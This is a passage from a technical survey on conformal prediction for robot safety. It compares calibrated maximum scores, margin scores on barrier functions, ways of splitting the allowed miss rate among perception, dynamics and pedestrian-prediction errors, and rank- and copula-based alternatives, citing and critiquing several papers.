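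The scales in this system vary because the model predicts a covariance for each joint, a measure of how uncertain the joint's position is in each direction. The score measures the error relative to that covariance. The identity still holds because the model fixes the covariance before the true position is known. With the same threshold, the region around a joint can therefore be larger in a difficult scene than in an easy one.

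### Forecasts that remain valid after newer ones arrive

A robot that replans makes many forecasts of the same future moment. At time zero it predicts where the pedestrian will be at step 10, and it does so again at steps 1, 2 and so on. Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, include all of these forecasts in one maximum:

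R = max over t < τ of ‖Y(τ) − Ŷ(τ | t)‖ / σ(τ | t).

Y(τ) is the combined position of all agents at time τ, Ŷ(τ | t) is the forecast of it made at time t, and σ(τ | t) is the scale for that pair of times. A mission of T steps has T(T+1)/2 such pairs, or 210 for T = 20. Multiplying the threshold by the scale gives a radius for each pair, and with probability at least 1−α, all 210 forecast errors are simultaneously within their radii.

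In the pedestrian planner with the union bound, a new forecast may rule out the path the robot is already following and leave no alternative. Stamouli and colleagues use the extra coverage to solve this problem. Their controller plans to the end of the mission at each step.

1. For each future moment, the planned position must keep a safe distance from the agents according to at least one of the forecasts made so far, including its radius.
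2. When new forecasts arrive, the controller may use them, but it may also keep relying on the older ones.
3. The rest of the previous plan satisfied the condition with the older forecasts, so it still satisfies it now.

If a plan exists at time zero, one therefore exists at every later step. This property is called recursive feasibility. The argument also requires the robot to follow its plan exactly, and Stamouli and colleagues assume that the robot's dynamics are known and deterministic.

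Joint coverage makes this choice of forecasts safe. The controller sees all the forecasts before picking the one that leaves it the most room, and that forecast may well be wrong. If each radius held only 95% of the time on its own, the chosen radius could miss more than 5% of the time. When all 210 radii hold at once, the chosen one holds too. A union bound over the 210 pairs would give the same protection, but at α = 0.05 it would need at least 4,199 calibration episodes for finite radii.

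### Objects that are about to fall

*Predictive Semantic Safety* extends the maximum to several objects. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, predicts their future motion. It has to recognise, for example, that a loose ceiling fixture may fall into the robot's path. The model predicts an interval in which the fixture will come off, and a separate motion model turns up to 17 possible release times into trajectories. For a stack of blocks or a row of dominoes, the vision-language model predicts the displacements directly.

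The engineer first fixes a list of triples, each made up of an object, an observation time and a future time. An episode's score is the largest scaled position error over the list. It measures the error of the complete procedure, from camera observation to predicted position, so the same score covers mistakes in measuring the object, interpreting the scene and modelling the fall.

If the model gives no valid prediction for a required triple, the episode's score is infinite. This prevents the engineer from lowering the threshold by dropping episodes in which the model failed. With 1,000 calibration episodes and an allowed miss rate of 0.05, the threshold is the 951st smallest score. It therefore stays finite with up to 49 failed episodes, but a fiftieth would make every radius infinite.

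The robot treats each object as a disc around its mean predicted position. The disc's radius is the sum of the object's size, the calibrated error radius and the spread between the release-time hypotheses. The guarantee would hold without the last term, which only adds caution, because the score measures the distance from the mean prediction. A safety filter checks whether the robot could still brake without entering any disc, and changes the commanded motion as little as possible to preserve that ability.

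*Predictive Semantic Safety* tested the system with a simulated four-legged robot in 30 physical cases, each with five starting poses. For each method, the table gives the share of the 150 episodes in which the robot hit neither a hazard nor a fixed obstacle. Stopping short of the goal counted as safe.

| Method | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| Safety filter using current obstacle positions | 20.0% |
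| OmniVLA, a learned navigation model | 37.3% |
| Braking check using current obstacle positions | 43.3% |
| Full system without the calibrated radius | 98.7% |
| Full system | 99.3% |

In a separate trial, the robot began braking at 2.88 seconds, almost three seconds before the fixture came off. With prediction switched off, it kept walking and collided with the falling fixture at 6.3 seconds.

These results are good evidence for anticipating physical events, but they provide very little evidence about the calibrated maximum. The full system was safe in 149 episodes and the version without the calibrated radius in 148. Once the robot could foresee the fall, the cases may have been too easy for the extra margin to matter. Also, the safe-episode rate counts collisions, so it doesn't test the joint coverage of the radii.

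The guarantee does not cover everything that could cause a collision. It applies only to the objects on the engineer's list, and only at the listed future times, not between them. It also assumes that the robot does not set those objects in motion, for instance by knocking against the stack. The filter models the robot as an accelerating point, and the calibration does not bound how far the walking body strays from that motion. Knowing where an object may fall also does not ensure that the robot has time to avoid it.

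### State estimates between samples

Jahanshahi and Chen deal with the times between samples for a different component, the state estimator. Their simulated robot estimates its velocity from noisy position measurements. Each run's score is its largest estimation error at any sampling time. With 500 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 476th smallest score, 0.0742. This single threshold bounds the error at every sampling time in a five-second run.

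Extending the bound to the times between samples assumes a known limit on how fast the error can grow. In the paper's example, the error can increase by at most 0.0146 per second. With samples 0.02 seconds apart, this adds only about 0.0003 to the radius. The extension uses none of α because it is a deterministic bound, but it is only as reliable as the assumed growth limit.

Their controller uses a control barrier-value function, a precomputed function of the estimated state that indicates whether the robot can still stay safe despite the worst disturbance. They compute it for obstacles enlarged by the error radius. As long as the controller keeps the function at or above zero, the true state stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 95%. In simulation, the robot stayed safe more often than that. Jahanshahi and Chen attribute the difference to the worst-case disturbance model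 and the growth bound, both of which are applied after the conformal step.

A new radius can change how the robot steers, which can change the estimation errors. The calibration runs were therefore recorded with the safety filter on, and the calibration was repeated until the radius settled. This was easy in the paper's example because the control input cancels out of the error equation, so steering doesn't affect the errors.

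Calibration is harder when other agents react to the robot. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, first calibrate with a controller that ignores prediction uncertainty, then deploy one that uses the resulting radii, record new interactions and calibrate again. They prove that this process converges if the radii and the recorded behaviour each respond weakly enough to changes in the other. In simulations with two and three agents, repeated calibration improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. A maximum score still needs this recalibration because its guarantee, like that of any other conformal bound, depends on exchangeable episodes.

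Binny and Dixit take the maximum over all times and agents in an episode, but set a separate threshold for each look-ahead distance. If a plan relies on forecasts one to five steps ahead, each with a 1% miss rate, the union bound guarantees joint coverage of at least 95%.

### Several kinds of component in one score

None of these methods puts perception, robot dynamics and agent prediction in the same maximum. The table shows what each one covers.

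| Work | The maximum runs over | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lindemann and colleagues | sensors, time steps, or steps and agents | sensing, state estimation or agent prediction, in separate examples |
| *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* | body joints and future steps | human motion prediction |
| Stamouli and colleagues | observation times and future times | agent prediction |
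| *Predictive Semantic Safety* | objects, observation times and future times | object motion prediction |
| Jahanshahi and Chen | sampling times | state estimation |
| Binny and Dixit | times and agents, for each look-ahead distance | agent prediction |

In every case, the score excludes the rest of the robot. Stamouli and colleagues assume the robot's dynamics are known exactly, while Jahanshahi and Chen assume known dynamics with a bounded disturbance.

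A system can have several learned stages but only one kind of error to calibrate. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), a planner tested on steering a vehicle with a trailer, predicts motion in stages and calibrates the complete predicted trajectory instead of each stage. Its score is the largest scaled error over all pose coordinates and future steps. Including orientation matters because a small error in angle can move the trailer a long way, even on a nearly straight path. This approach works when the stages form a chain with a single output. In the corridor, the robot's displacement and the pedestrian's position are separate quantities, so the score must include both errors.

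The theorem allows one calibrated maximum over different kinds of component, because the identity holds for any finite list of errors with positive scales. Work on predicting several unlike quantities at once also suggests this is practical. *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization* (Fan and Sesia, 2025) puts the errors of different outputs on a common scale and calibrates them together without modelling how they depend on one another. In its experiments on simulated and real data, this could produce tighter intervals than existing methods with valid joint coverage. But those outputs came from ordinary regression problems, not from a robot whose components influence one another through its motion. Doing the same for perception, dynamics and pedestrian prediction requires recording all three errors in the same runs, which may be why the published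 robotics examples stay within one kind of component.

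## The case for calibrating the safety margin directly

An engineer who has recorded all the errors in the same runs may not need error radii. At each step, the robot in the corridor is safe if the three errors add up to less than the spare gap, which is the planned gap minus the 0.55 m at which the bodies touch, so no error needs its own limit. With radii of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.20 m, a pedestrian error of 0.21 m counts as a miss, but the robot is still safe if the other two errors add up to less than 0.07 m. The third option is therefore to calibrate the one number the safety condition uses.

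### From three errors to one shortfall

The simplest such number is the sum E₁ + E₂ + E₃ at the step where it is largest. In the nine invented episodes, the three listed errors add up to between 15.8 and 29.1 cm. The listed errors may come from different steps, so these sums are, if anything, too high. For 90% coverage, the threshold is again the ninth-ranked score, 29.1 cm, so the robot must plan a gap of more than 0.841 m, compared with 0.875 m for the maximum score.

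On the same episodes, calibrating the sum of the errors never requires a larger gap than calibrating the maximum score, provided each scale is the same at every time step. In every episode, each error is at most R times its scale, so the sum of the errors is at most R times the sum of the scales. The same bound therefore holds for the scores at rank k. The saving comes from episodes like the sixth, which had the largest pedestrian error but ordinary perception and dynamics errors. Three separate radii have to leave room for all three errors to reach their limits at once.

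The sum still assumes that every error points in the worst direction. Suppose the planned gap is 1 m and the pedestrian ends up 25 cm from the predicted position. An error straight towards the robot shrinks the gap to 0.75 m, but a sideways error widens it to about 1.03 m, and an error straight away from the robot widens it to 1.25 m.

To take direction into account, the engineer can use the largest shortfall at any step as the score, where the shortfall is the planned gap minus the true gap. If the calibrated threshold is q, then with probability at least 1−α the true gap is never more than q below the planned gap, so a planned gap of more than 0.55 m + q prevents a collision. A score that measures how much of its planned safety margin the robot lost is called a margin score.

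Between the shortfall and the sum lies a third quantity, the combined error. This is the distance between the pedestrian's planned and true position as seen from the robot, after the three errors have partly cancelled or reinforced one another. At every step,

planned gap − true gap ≤ combined error ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₃,

so the calibrated thresholds come in the same order. The combined error and the sum allow for any direction, whereas the shortfall depends on which side of the pedestrian the robot chose to pass.

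### Control barrier functions

Many robots replace the gap test with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. For the corridor, h could be the squared gap minus 0.55². The controller may only choose actions for which

h(next state) ≥ (1−γ) × h(current state),

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. If h starts at or above zero, it stays there. With γ = 0.1 and a gap of 1 m, the gap may shrink to about 0.96 m in the next step, and the permitted loss becomes smaller as the robot gets closer. A safety filter can enforce this condition.

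The continuous-time version requires B ≥ 0, where B is the rate at which h changes under the chosen action plus an increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0. Perception, dynamics and prediction errors can all affect B, but whether an action is acceptable depends only on B.

An engineer with an error radius r for the dynamics model would require the model's value of B to be at least r times the length of the gradient of h. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) derives this margin from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The margin is the most that an error of length r can lower B, and an error lowers B by that much only if it points exactly in the direction in which h falls fastest.

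### The barrier-error score

Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2024), in *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, calibrate the error in B itself. Their robots have a motion model, but the distribution of the noise affecting them is unknown.

1. Compute B from the state that the motion model predicted.
2. When the robot has moved, compute B̂ from the state it actually reached.
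3. Use |B̂ − B| as the score, and take a high quantile of past scores as the threshold.
4. Allow only actions for which the predicted B is at least as large as the threshold.

The barrier error is at most a constant times the state error. Because that constant covers the worst case, a margin derived from a radius on the state error would usually be larger than one calibrated directly on B.

Scores from a moving robot are not exchangeable, so Zhou and colleagues use adaptive conformal prediction. It lowers the working miss rate after every miss, which raises the threshold, and increases that rate slightly after every success. This controls only the long-run average frequency of misses. Their bound on average safety over H steps is 1−α minus a correction that always exceeds 1/H. Most of their simulations use H = 8 and α = 0.05, so the guaranteed average is below 82.5%.

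The robots did much better than that in simulation. Over 20 random seeds, with up to 30 robots crossing an open space, robots with an ordinary barrier filter collided and robots with the calibrated margin did not. But motion noise was the only source of error, so the experiment doesn't show how the score behaves when several learned components fail together.

The absolute value in the score also has a drawback, because it treats a state that turns out safer than predicted as an error, just like one that turns out more dangerous. In a follow-up, *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate separate upper and lower limits that vary with the state. Both versions completed all 100 runs without a collision for each of three kinds of noise, on a wheeled robot and on a quadrotor. Under uniform noise,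 the wheeled robot's closest approach to a round obstacle was 1.3% of the obstacle's radius with the earlier version and 0.4% with the newer one, so the newer version wasted less space.

Even the newer interval uses part of α on errors that make the robot safer. A one-sided score avoids this. For instance, *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) scores a learned safety function by how much it overestimates safety, and gives every underestimate a score of zero.

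### Barrier errors among pedestrians

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, apply the barrier error to a robot that moves among people. They compute B once from a person's actual movements and once from movements sampled from a learned model of human behaviour. They then use conformal risk control to choose a margin λ. This method limits the average of a loss, whereas ordinary conformal prediction limits the probability of a miss. The loss is the amount by which the barrier error exceeds λ, or zero if it doesn't.

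They use Markov's inequality to obtain a probability. If the average excess is at most a, the probability that the excess is greater than ε is at most a/ε. The filter therefore needs a total margin of λ + ε. They set a = 0.01 and write that this should roughly correspond to 99% safety. But for the bound to give 99%, ε would have to be at least 0.01/0.01 = 1. In their setup, with a safety radius of 1 m, this value of ε alone would keep a stationary robot at least 1.41 m from a stationary person. Their algorithm applies λ without ε, so the theorem doesn't guarantee it 99% safety. The theorem also covers only one time step, and a run in their simpler scenario has 80.

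The calibration data come from simulated encounters in which the robot's filter had no margin for prediction error. These data are used to compute suitable margins for different moments of an encounter and to train a small neural network to predict λ from the current situation. In the simpler of the two scenarios, one person walks towards the robot, with 100 runs per method. The other has a crowd whose behaviour model was trained on recorded pedestrians, with 100 runs on each of five layouts.

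| Method | Collisions, one person | Goal reached, one person | Collisions, crowd | Goal reached, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter without a margin | 16.0% | 100.0% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed calibrated margin | 0.0% | 14.0% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Margin adjusted to the situation | 2.0% | 78.0% | 3.0% | 84.8% |
| Sampling-based planner (MPPI) | – | – | 34.4% | 77.6% |

Adjusting the margin clearly helped. With a fixed margin, which had to be large enough for the most uncertain moments, the robot rarely reached its goal in time. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot does not quite meet the 99% target, which they attribute to errors in the network that predicts λ. None of the methods compared used separate error radii, so the results are stronger evidence for adjustable margins than for choosing margin scores over radii.

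### The clearance of a selected driving trajectory

A planner that chooses among several candidate trajectories by favoring large predicted clearance tends to select those whose clearance it has overestimated, so a margin calibrated on typical candidates will be too small. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, solve this by calibrating after the selection.

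The score is the predicted clearance of the selected trajectory minus its clearance from the other road users' recorded movements. The clearance calculation treats vehicles as rectangles, and its result never exceeds the exact distance between them, so a lower limit on the calculated clearance is also a lower limit on the real one. A whole driving session counts as one calibration episode, and its score is the largest such difference across the moments when the planner chose a trajectory.

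Chang and Ahmed tested the method on 300 sessions from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded drives, with 100 each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They used 150 sessions for calibration and 150 for testing. In each session, an existing planner proposed 15 trajectories lasting four seconds. The predictor considered at most 12 nearby road users, but the true clearance included everyone in the recording, so an overlooked cyclist raised the score just as a badly predicted one did.

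The study compared two ways of predicting clearance, one using a single forecast and the other averaging clearance over the worst 30% or 10% of sampled futures. A trajectory received a certificate if its predicted clearance was at least the calibrated threshold.

| Predicted clearance | Target coverage | Threshold | Observed coverage | Trajectories certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 90% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% |
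| Worst 30% of futures | 90% | 0.03 m | 96.0% | 87.3% |
| Worst 10% of futures | 90% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% |
| Single forecast | 95% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% |
| Worst 30% of futures | 95% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 86.0% |
| Worst 10% of futures | 95% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% |

The thresholds are not directly comparable, because the pessimistic predictions already contain some caution. The pessimistic predictions also do better on the share of certified trajectories, which is a fairer measure. Conformal calibration makes any of the predictions valid, but the car can seldom use a certificate based on a poor prediction.

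This is probably the best test of a margin score so far, though it covers less than a full safety claim. The experiment used only one planning moment per session, so it didn't test the maximum over a session. The score also assumes that the car follows its selected trajectory exactly and that other drivers don't react to it. In a separate simulation where the car drove and replanned, Chang and Ahmed used an uncalibrated version of the rule, for which they claim no guarantee. The mean smallest clearance was 1.238 m, compared with 1.223 m for the original planner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

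### One condition and one way of choosing actions

The main drawback of a margin score is its narrow certificate. A threshold for B applies to only one barrier function and one constraint on it. Error radii for positions can support many conditions, such as keeping clear of a wall as well as a pedestrian.

The certificate also holds only for the action-selection procedure used in calibration. Suppose the pedestrians in the corridor tend to drift to the left of their predicted paths, and the robot always passes on their right. Most shortfalls are then negative, and the calibrated margin is small. If a new planner passes on the left, the same drift brings the pedestrians closer and the margin is no longer valid. The three error radii would remain valid, provided the component errors don't depend on the robot's path. Chang and Ahmed therefore require the whole selection procedure to stay fixed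 after calibration. Their selection rule picked a different trajectory from the original planner's in about 90% of sessions, so a certificate for one would be of little use for the other.

Error radii can also fail if the component errors depend on the robot's actions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which the dynamics model reverses the effect of the control input. Every calibration run is safe because the calibration controller happens to push in the direction that is actually safe. The filter then uses the calibrated error radius, pushes hard in the direction that is safe under the model, and makes every run unsafe.

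Their remedy is to change the controller gradually. After each round of calibration, the new margin must be at least the new threshold plus a bound on how much the scores could rise under the updated controller. This preserves the guarantee from one round to the next, but computing the bound requires known limits on how sharply the system and controller respond, and the bound can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

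Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, instead calibrate the margin while the robot operates. Their one-sided score is the amount by which h falls below its predicted value. The robot starts with a large margin that the engineer knows is safe and tests smaller ones on its own observations. For each candidate margin, it keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1, grows whenever the score stays within the margin and shrinks whenever it doesn't. In their introductory example, the evidence is multiplied by 1.05 or 0.55 at each step, and the robot accepts the margin once the evidence reaches 20, which takes at least 62 steps. The chance of ever accepting a margin whose risk was too high throughout the test is at most 1/20.

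This approach requires no earlier data set, and the controller may change during the test. But the robot can use an accepted margin only if the engineer can bound how much the risk has risen since the margin was accepted. In a simulated maze with a permitted risk of 30% per step, the simplest version of this bound reduced the average margin by 3%. A version that used more knowledge of the obstacles and disturbances reduced it by 48%. Neither version exceeded the permitted risk in any run. Two adaptive conformal methods exceeded it at some point in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs. A permitted risk of 30% is far too high for a robot among people, and lower risks take longer to certify.

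### Finding the component at fault

A margin score also doesn't show what caused a shortfall. If the true gap falls 40 cm short, the score is 40 cm whether the robot misjudged its own position or the pedestrian turned round. With separate radii, an engineer who can measure the errors afterwards can see which one exceeded its limit.

Research on runtime verification, which checks a system against a formal requirement while it operates, has dealt with the same trade-off for several years. The requirement has a robustness value, which is positive when the system satisfies it. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) presents a direct method, which calibrates this value, and an indirect method, which bounds the future states and uses those bounds to derive a limit on the value. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes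 the direct method as precise but uninformative about the cause of a violation. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps both methods for groups of drones, calling the direct one "accurate" and the indirect one "interpretable".

An engineer could use both for a robot as well, basing the safety claim on a margin score and recording the component errors for diagnosis. The record needs no share of α if the safety claim doesn't rely on it.

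Replacing a component also takes more work. A new pedestrian predictor changes the shortfall, so the engineer has to recalibrate the margin on complete runs. Calibration requires only the planned and true gaps, not a separate measurement of each component's error. But both gaps must come from runs of the whole system, because pairing errors at random from separate recordings would assume the errors are independent.

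### A maximum over plans or conditions

A margin score can regain some generality by taking a maximum over a fixed set of plans. For the corridor, the engineer might list passing on the left, passing on the right, and stopping. The score is the largest shortfall that any of these plans would have had in the episode, so the calibrated margin holds for all three at once. The planner may choose among them by any rule, including one that the engineer changes later, as long as the choice doesn't affect how people move. Chang and Ahmed mention this option for certifying all 15 candidate trajectories but don't test it.

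The same method works for several safety conditions. *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) checks five conditions on a learned motion controller and uses the largest violation as its score. If the conditions have different units, the engineer again has to choose how to scale them.

As with the maximum score, adding a plan to the list can enlarge the margin but never shrink it. If the list included plans in every direction, the largest shortfall would equal the combined error, and taking direction into account would no longer help. The engineer also has to work out what would have happened under plans the robot didn't carry out. This is fairly easy with recorded traffic if other drivers would not have reacted, but a robot's dynamics error on a path it never drove is unknown.

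## How the allowed miss rate is divided among components

A claim that rests on a single calibrated margin can use the whole allowed miss rate α, but a claim that rests on several error radii has to divide α among them. With the union bound, the engineer divides it explicitly by choosing miss rates α₁, α₂ and α₃ that add up to α. With the maximum score, the division depends on the scales sⱼ. Component j misses when its error exceeds q·sⱼ, so a larger scale gives it a larger radius and fewer misses, which leaves more of α for the others. The engineer chooses the scales beforehand and calibration determines only the threshold q, so the ratios between the radii are the same as the ratios between the scales.

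### A long-tailed predictor and an accurate dynamics model

Take two components with invented error distributions. The pedestrian predictor is usually good but occasionally very wrong, and the dynamics model predicts the robot's heading accurately:

P(pedestrian error > x) = (0.1/x)² for x ≥ 0.1 m

P(heading error > y) = exp(−y/0.005), with y in radians.

One pedestrian error in a hundred exceeds 1 m, and one heading error in a hundred exceeds 0.023 rad, or 1.3°. The robot drives 2 m, so a heading error of y moves its end point by at most 2y metres. The robot therefore needs a margin equal to the pedestrian radius plus twice the heading radius. The values in the table hold if the errors are independent, α = 0.05, and there are enough data to find every quantile exactly.

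| Method | Pedestrian radius | Heading radius | Margin | Pedestrian miss rate | Heading miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound, equal shares | 0.632 m | 0.018 rad | 0.67 m | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Union bound, unequal shares | 0.456 m | 0.031 rad | 0.52 m | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Maximum without scales, metres and radians | 0.447 m | 0.447 rad | 1.34 m | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Maximum without scales, metres and degrees | 0.930 m | 0.016 rad | 0.96 m | 1.2% | 3.9% |
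| Maximum, each error divided by its 95% quantile | 0.579 m | 0.019 rad | 0.62 m | 3.0% | 2.1% |

Without scales, the pedestrian predictor determines both radii. The heading radius is 0.447 rad (about 26°), roughly 30 times what the dynamics model needs for 95% coverage. Recording angles in degrees instead of radians reduces the margin from 1.34 m to 0.96 m, even though the robot hasn't changed.

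Dividing each error by its own 95% quantile removes the dependence on units but doesn't give the components equal miss rates. Each radius has to be about 29% larger than its quantile for both to hold at once 95% of the time. This increase removes fewer misses from a long-tailed error than from a short-tailed one, so the pedestrian predictor, whose error has the longer tail, gets the larger share of the allowed misses.

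### Unequal shares in the union bound

In this example, replacing equal shares of 2.5% with 4.8% for the pedestrian radius and 0.2% for the heading model saves 15 cm of margin. The pedestrian radius shrinks by almost 18 cm, while the lower miss rate for the heading model adds only 2.5 cm. A component with long-tailed errors should usually get most of the allowance.

The best split minimises the sum of the radii, all expressed in metres of margin, while keeping the sum of the miss rates equal to α. At the optimum, moving a little of the allowance from one component to another does not change the sum of the radii. For smooth distributions, this happens when each component's error has the same probability density at its radius.

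A component with an allowed miss rate of 0.2% needs at least 499 calibration episodes to get a finite radius, compared with 39 for a miss rate of 2.5%. Collecting that many episodes is easier when the component with the small share is a dynamics model, because the robot can record its own motion with little effort.

### Simple scales from a separate set

With the maximum score, the simplest rule is to set aside some tuning episodes and divide each error by its largest value in them. This makes errors in metres and radians comparable, but the largest value is an unstable scale for a long-tailed error. In the example, the largest pedestrian error in 50 tuning episodes has an 80% chance of lying between 0.47 and 2.18 m, a factor of almost five. The corresponding range for the heading error spans a factor of two. A quantile such as the 90th percentile varies much less from one tuning set to another.

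### Scales chosen by optimisation

Cleaveland and colleagues use tuning episodes to search for the scales that give the lowest threshold. Their method covers the T time steps of a forecast and works with weights wⱼ = 1/sⱼ. If Eᵢⱼ is the error at step j in tuning episode i, the program is:

minimise the (1−α)-quantile of R₁, …, R_N over the weights

subject to Rᵢ = max(w₁Eᵢ₁, …, w_T Eᵢ_T) for every episode i,

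w₁ + … + w_T = 1, and wⱼ ≥ 0 for every j.

The weights must sum to one; otherwise, the program could set them all to zero. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that if none of the recorded errors is zero, the optimal weights are all positive, so every radius is finite.

Two parts of this program are awkward for a solver. The first is the maximum, which an exact encoding handles with a yes-or-no variable for every episode and time step, marking which error is the largest. Cleaveland and colleagues drop these variables and require only that Rᵢ ≥ wⱼEᵢⱼ for every j. Rᵢ may then be larger than the true maximum, but the optimal value stays the same:

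1. Every solution of the exact program also satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the relaxed optimum cannot be higher than the exact one.
2. Take any solution of the relaxed program and lower each Rᵢ to the true maximum. The weights remain allowed, and lowering some values can never raise their quantile. The exact optimum therefore cannot be higher than the relaxed one.

The two programs may still have different optimal weights, but in 100 trials on simulated pedestrians the weights were practically identical, and average solution time fell from 0.525 to 0.207 seconds.

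The other awkward part is the quantile, which is itself the solution of a small linear program. It is the number q that minimises the sum of (1−α)eᵢ⁺ + αeᵢ⁻, where eᵢ⁺ is the amount by which Rᵢ exceeds q and eᵢ⁻ the amount by which it falls short. To avoid one minimisation inside another, Cleaveland and colleagues replace the inner one by its optimality conditions. With a multiplier νᵢ for each episode, the whole program becomes:

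minimise q subject to

Rᵢ ≥ wⱼEᵢⱼ, w₁ + … + w_T = 1, wⱼ ≥ 0,

Rᵢ − q = eᵢ⁺ − eᵢ⁻, eᵢ⁺ ≥ 0, eᵢ⁻ ≥ 0,

−(1−α) ≤ νᵢ ≤ α, ν₁ + … + ν_N = 0,

eᵢ⁺(νᵢ + 1 − α) = 0, eᵢ⁻(α − νᵢ) = 0.

The conditions in the last line make this a linear complementarity program. Each requires the product of two non-negative quantities to be zero, so at least one of them must be zero. An episode above q therefore has νᵢ = −(1−α), and one below q has νᵢ = α. Because the multipliers sum to zero, a fraction α of the episodes must lie above q, apart from ties and rounding, so q is the 1−α quantile.

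For unlike components, the objective itself needs care. The radius for error j is rⱼ = q/wⱼ. Since the weights sum to one,

q = 1/(1/r₁ + … + 1/r_T).

This is the harmonic mean of the radii divided by T, and it depends mostly on the smallest radii. That is reasonable for the steps of one forecast, which share a unit and tend to have similar tails. It would work very badly in the two-component example. Even with heading errors converted to metres, the program would allocate nearly all of α to keeping the heading radius small, and the pedestrian radius would exceed 4 m.

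Cleaveland and colleagues leave applications beyond time series to future work. For a planner that adds its radii, a better objective would be to minimize the sum of the radii while keeping every error within its radius in a fraction 1−α of the tuning episodes.

### Why tuning needs its own episodes

Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights on one set of episodes and calibrate the threshold on a second set, so the usual guarantee for a maximum score applies. They cannot reuse the first set for calibration.

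Suppose an engineer has 19 episodes with three independent errors and divides each error by its largest value in those same episodes. The largest calibration score is then exactly 1. At α = 0.05, that score is the threshold, so each component's radius equals its largest recorded error. A new error stays within that radius with probability 19/20 for each component, so the joint coverage is 0.95³, or 85.7%, instead of the intended 95%.

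The rank argument fails because the scales were set using the 19 recorded episodes but not the new one, so their scores are not exchangeable. The union bound has a similar weakness if the engineer tries several splits on the calibration data and keeps the one with the smallest margin, because this favours splits whose radii came out too small by chance. Both shares and scales have to be fixed in advance or tuned on other data.

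A second split does fairly little harm when there are many episodes. In their pedestrian study, Cleaveland and colleagues used only 50 of 646 calibration trajectories to choose the 20 weights. In another study, on predicting a fighter jet's altitude, they used 100, 200 or 400 of 1,000 trajectories for tuning. Larger tuning sets gave slightly smaller regions, but the standard deviation of coverage over 100 trials rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and then 0.95 percentage points, because fewer trajectories remained for setting the threshold.

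Splitting the episodes into a tuning set and a calibration set hurts more when data are scarce. At α = 0.05, the calibration set needs at least 19 episodes for a finite threshold, even if few remain for tuning. Poor scales make the margin larger but don't reduce the coverage. The tuning episodes also don't have to be exchangeable with the later ones, so an engineer can take scales from a simulator or the training data and keep every real episode for calibration.

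Scales can also be computed from recent errors. He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, divide the squared error at each forecast length by a rolling average of earlier squared errors at that length, then average the results instead of taking their maximum. Their coverage bounds are approximate because they work with one long recording whose parts depend on one another. With separate episodes, an engineer could compute scales from the first seconds of each episode and keep the exact guarantee, because the same formula would score every episode.

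### Ranks in place of errors

Max-rank, the method of Timans and colleagues, needs no scales because it compares ranks:

1. Rank each component's n calibration errors from smallest to largest.
2. For each episode, keep the highest rank that any of its errors has.
3. Sort these n highest ranks and take the one at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Call it r.
4. Set each component's radius to its r-th smallest error.

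Changing the units from radians to degrees does not change the ranks, and one very large pedestrian error counts only as the highest rank. The method uses the same rank r for every component, so it is designed to give them equal miss rates.

That common miss rate depends on how the errors occur together. Timans and colleagues simulated five correlated errors at α = 0.05. The Bonferroni split fixes each miss rate at 1%, while max-rank allowed higher rates as the correlation grew. With perfect correlation, each miss rate can be the full 5%.

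Timans and colleagues state that max-rank preserves the conformal coverage guarantee, but the guarantee fails in the 19-episode example. At least one episode has rank 19 in some component, so r is 19, the radii are again the largest recorded errors, and joint coverage is again 85.7%. The guarantee fails because max-rank computes ranks from the calibration episodes alone, so the new episode is not treated like the others. The shortfall disappears as n grows. In simulations with uncorrelated errors, they needed roughly 100 calibration examples per component, which would be 300 for three components and 6,000 for sixty.

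### Copulas

A copula converts separate coverage levels into a joint one. If Fⱼ is the distribution function of error Eⱼ, the copula is

C(u₁, …, uₘ) = P(F₁(E₁) ≤ u₁, …, Fₘ(Eₘ) ≤ uₘ).

Given C, an engineer can look for levels with C(u₁, …, uₘ) ≥ 1−α and set each radius to the uⱼ-quantile of its error. Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau (2021), in *Copula-Based Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, give every error the same level u and compare three copulas:

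- The independent copula gives joint coverage uᵐ, which leads back to the Šidák level.
- The Gumbel copula has a parameter θ ≥ 1 that measures positive dependence, and its joint coverage is u raised to the power m^(1/θ). With three errors and α = 0.05, each error may miss 1.7% of the time if θ = 1 and 2.9% if θ = 2. This approaches 5% as θ grows.
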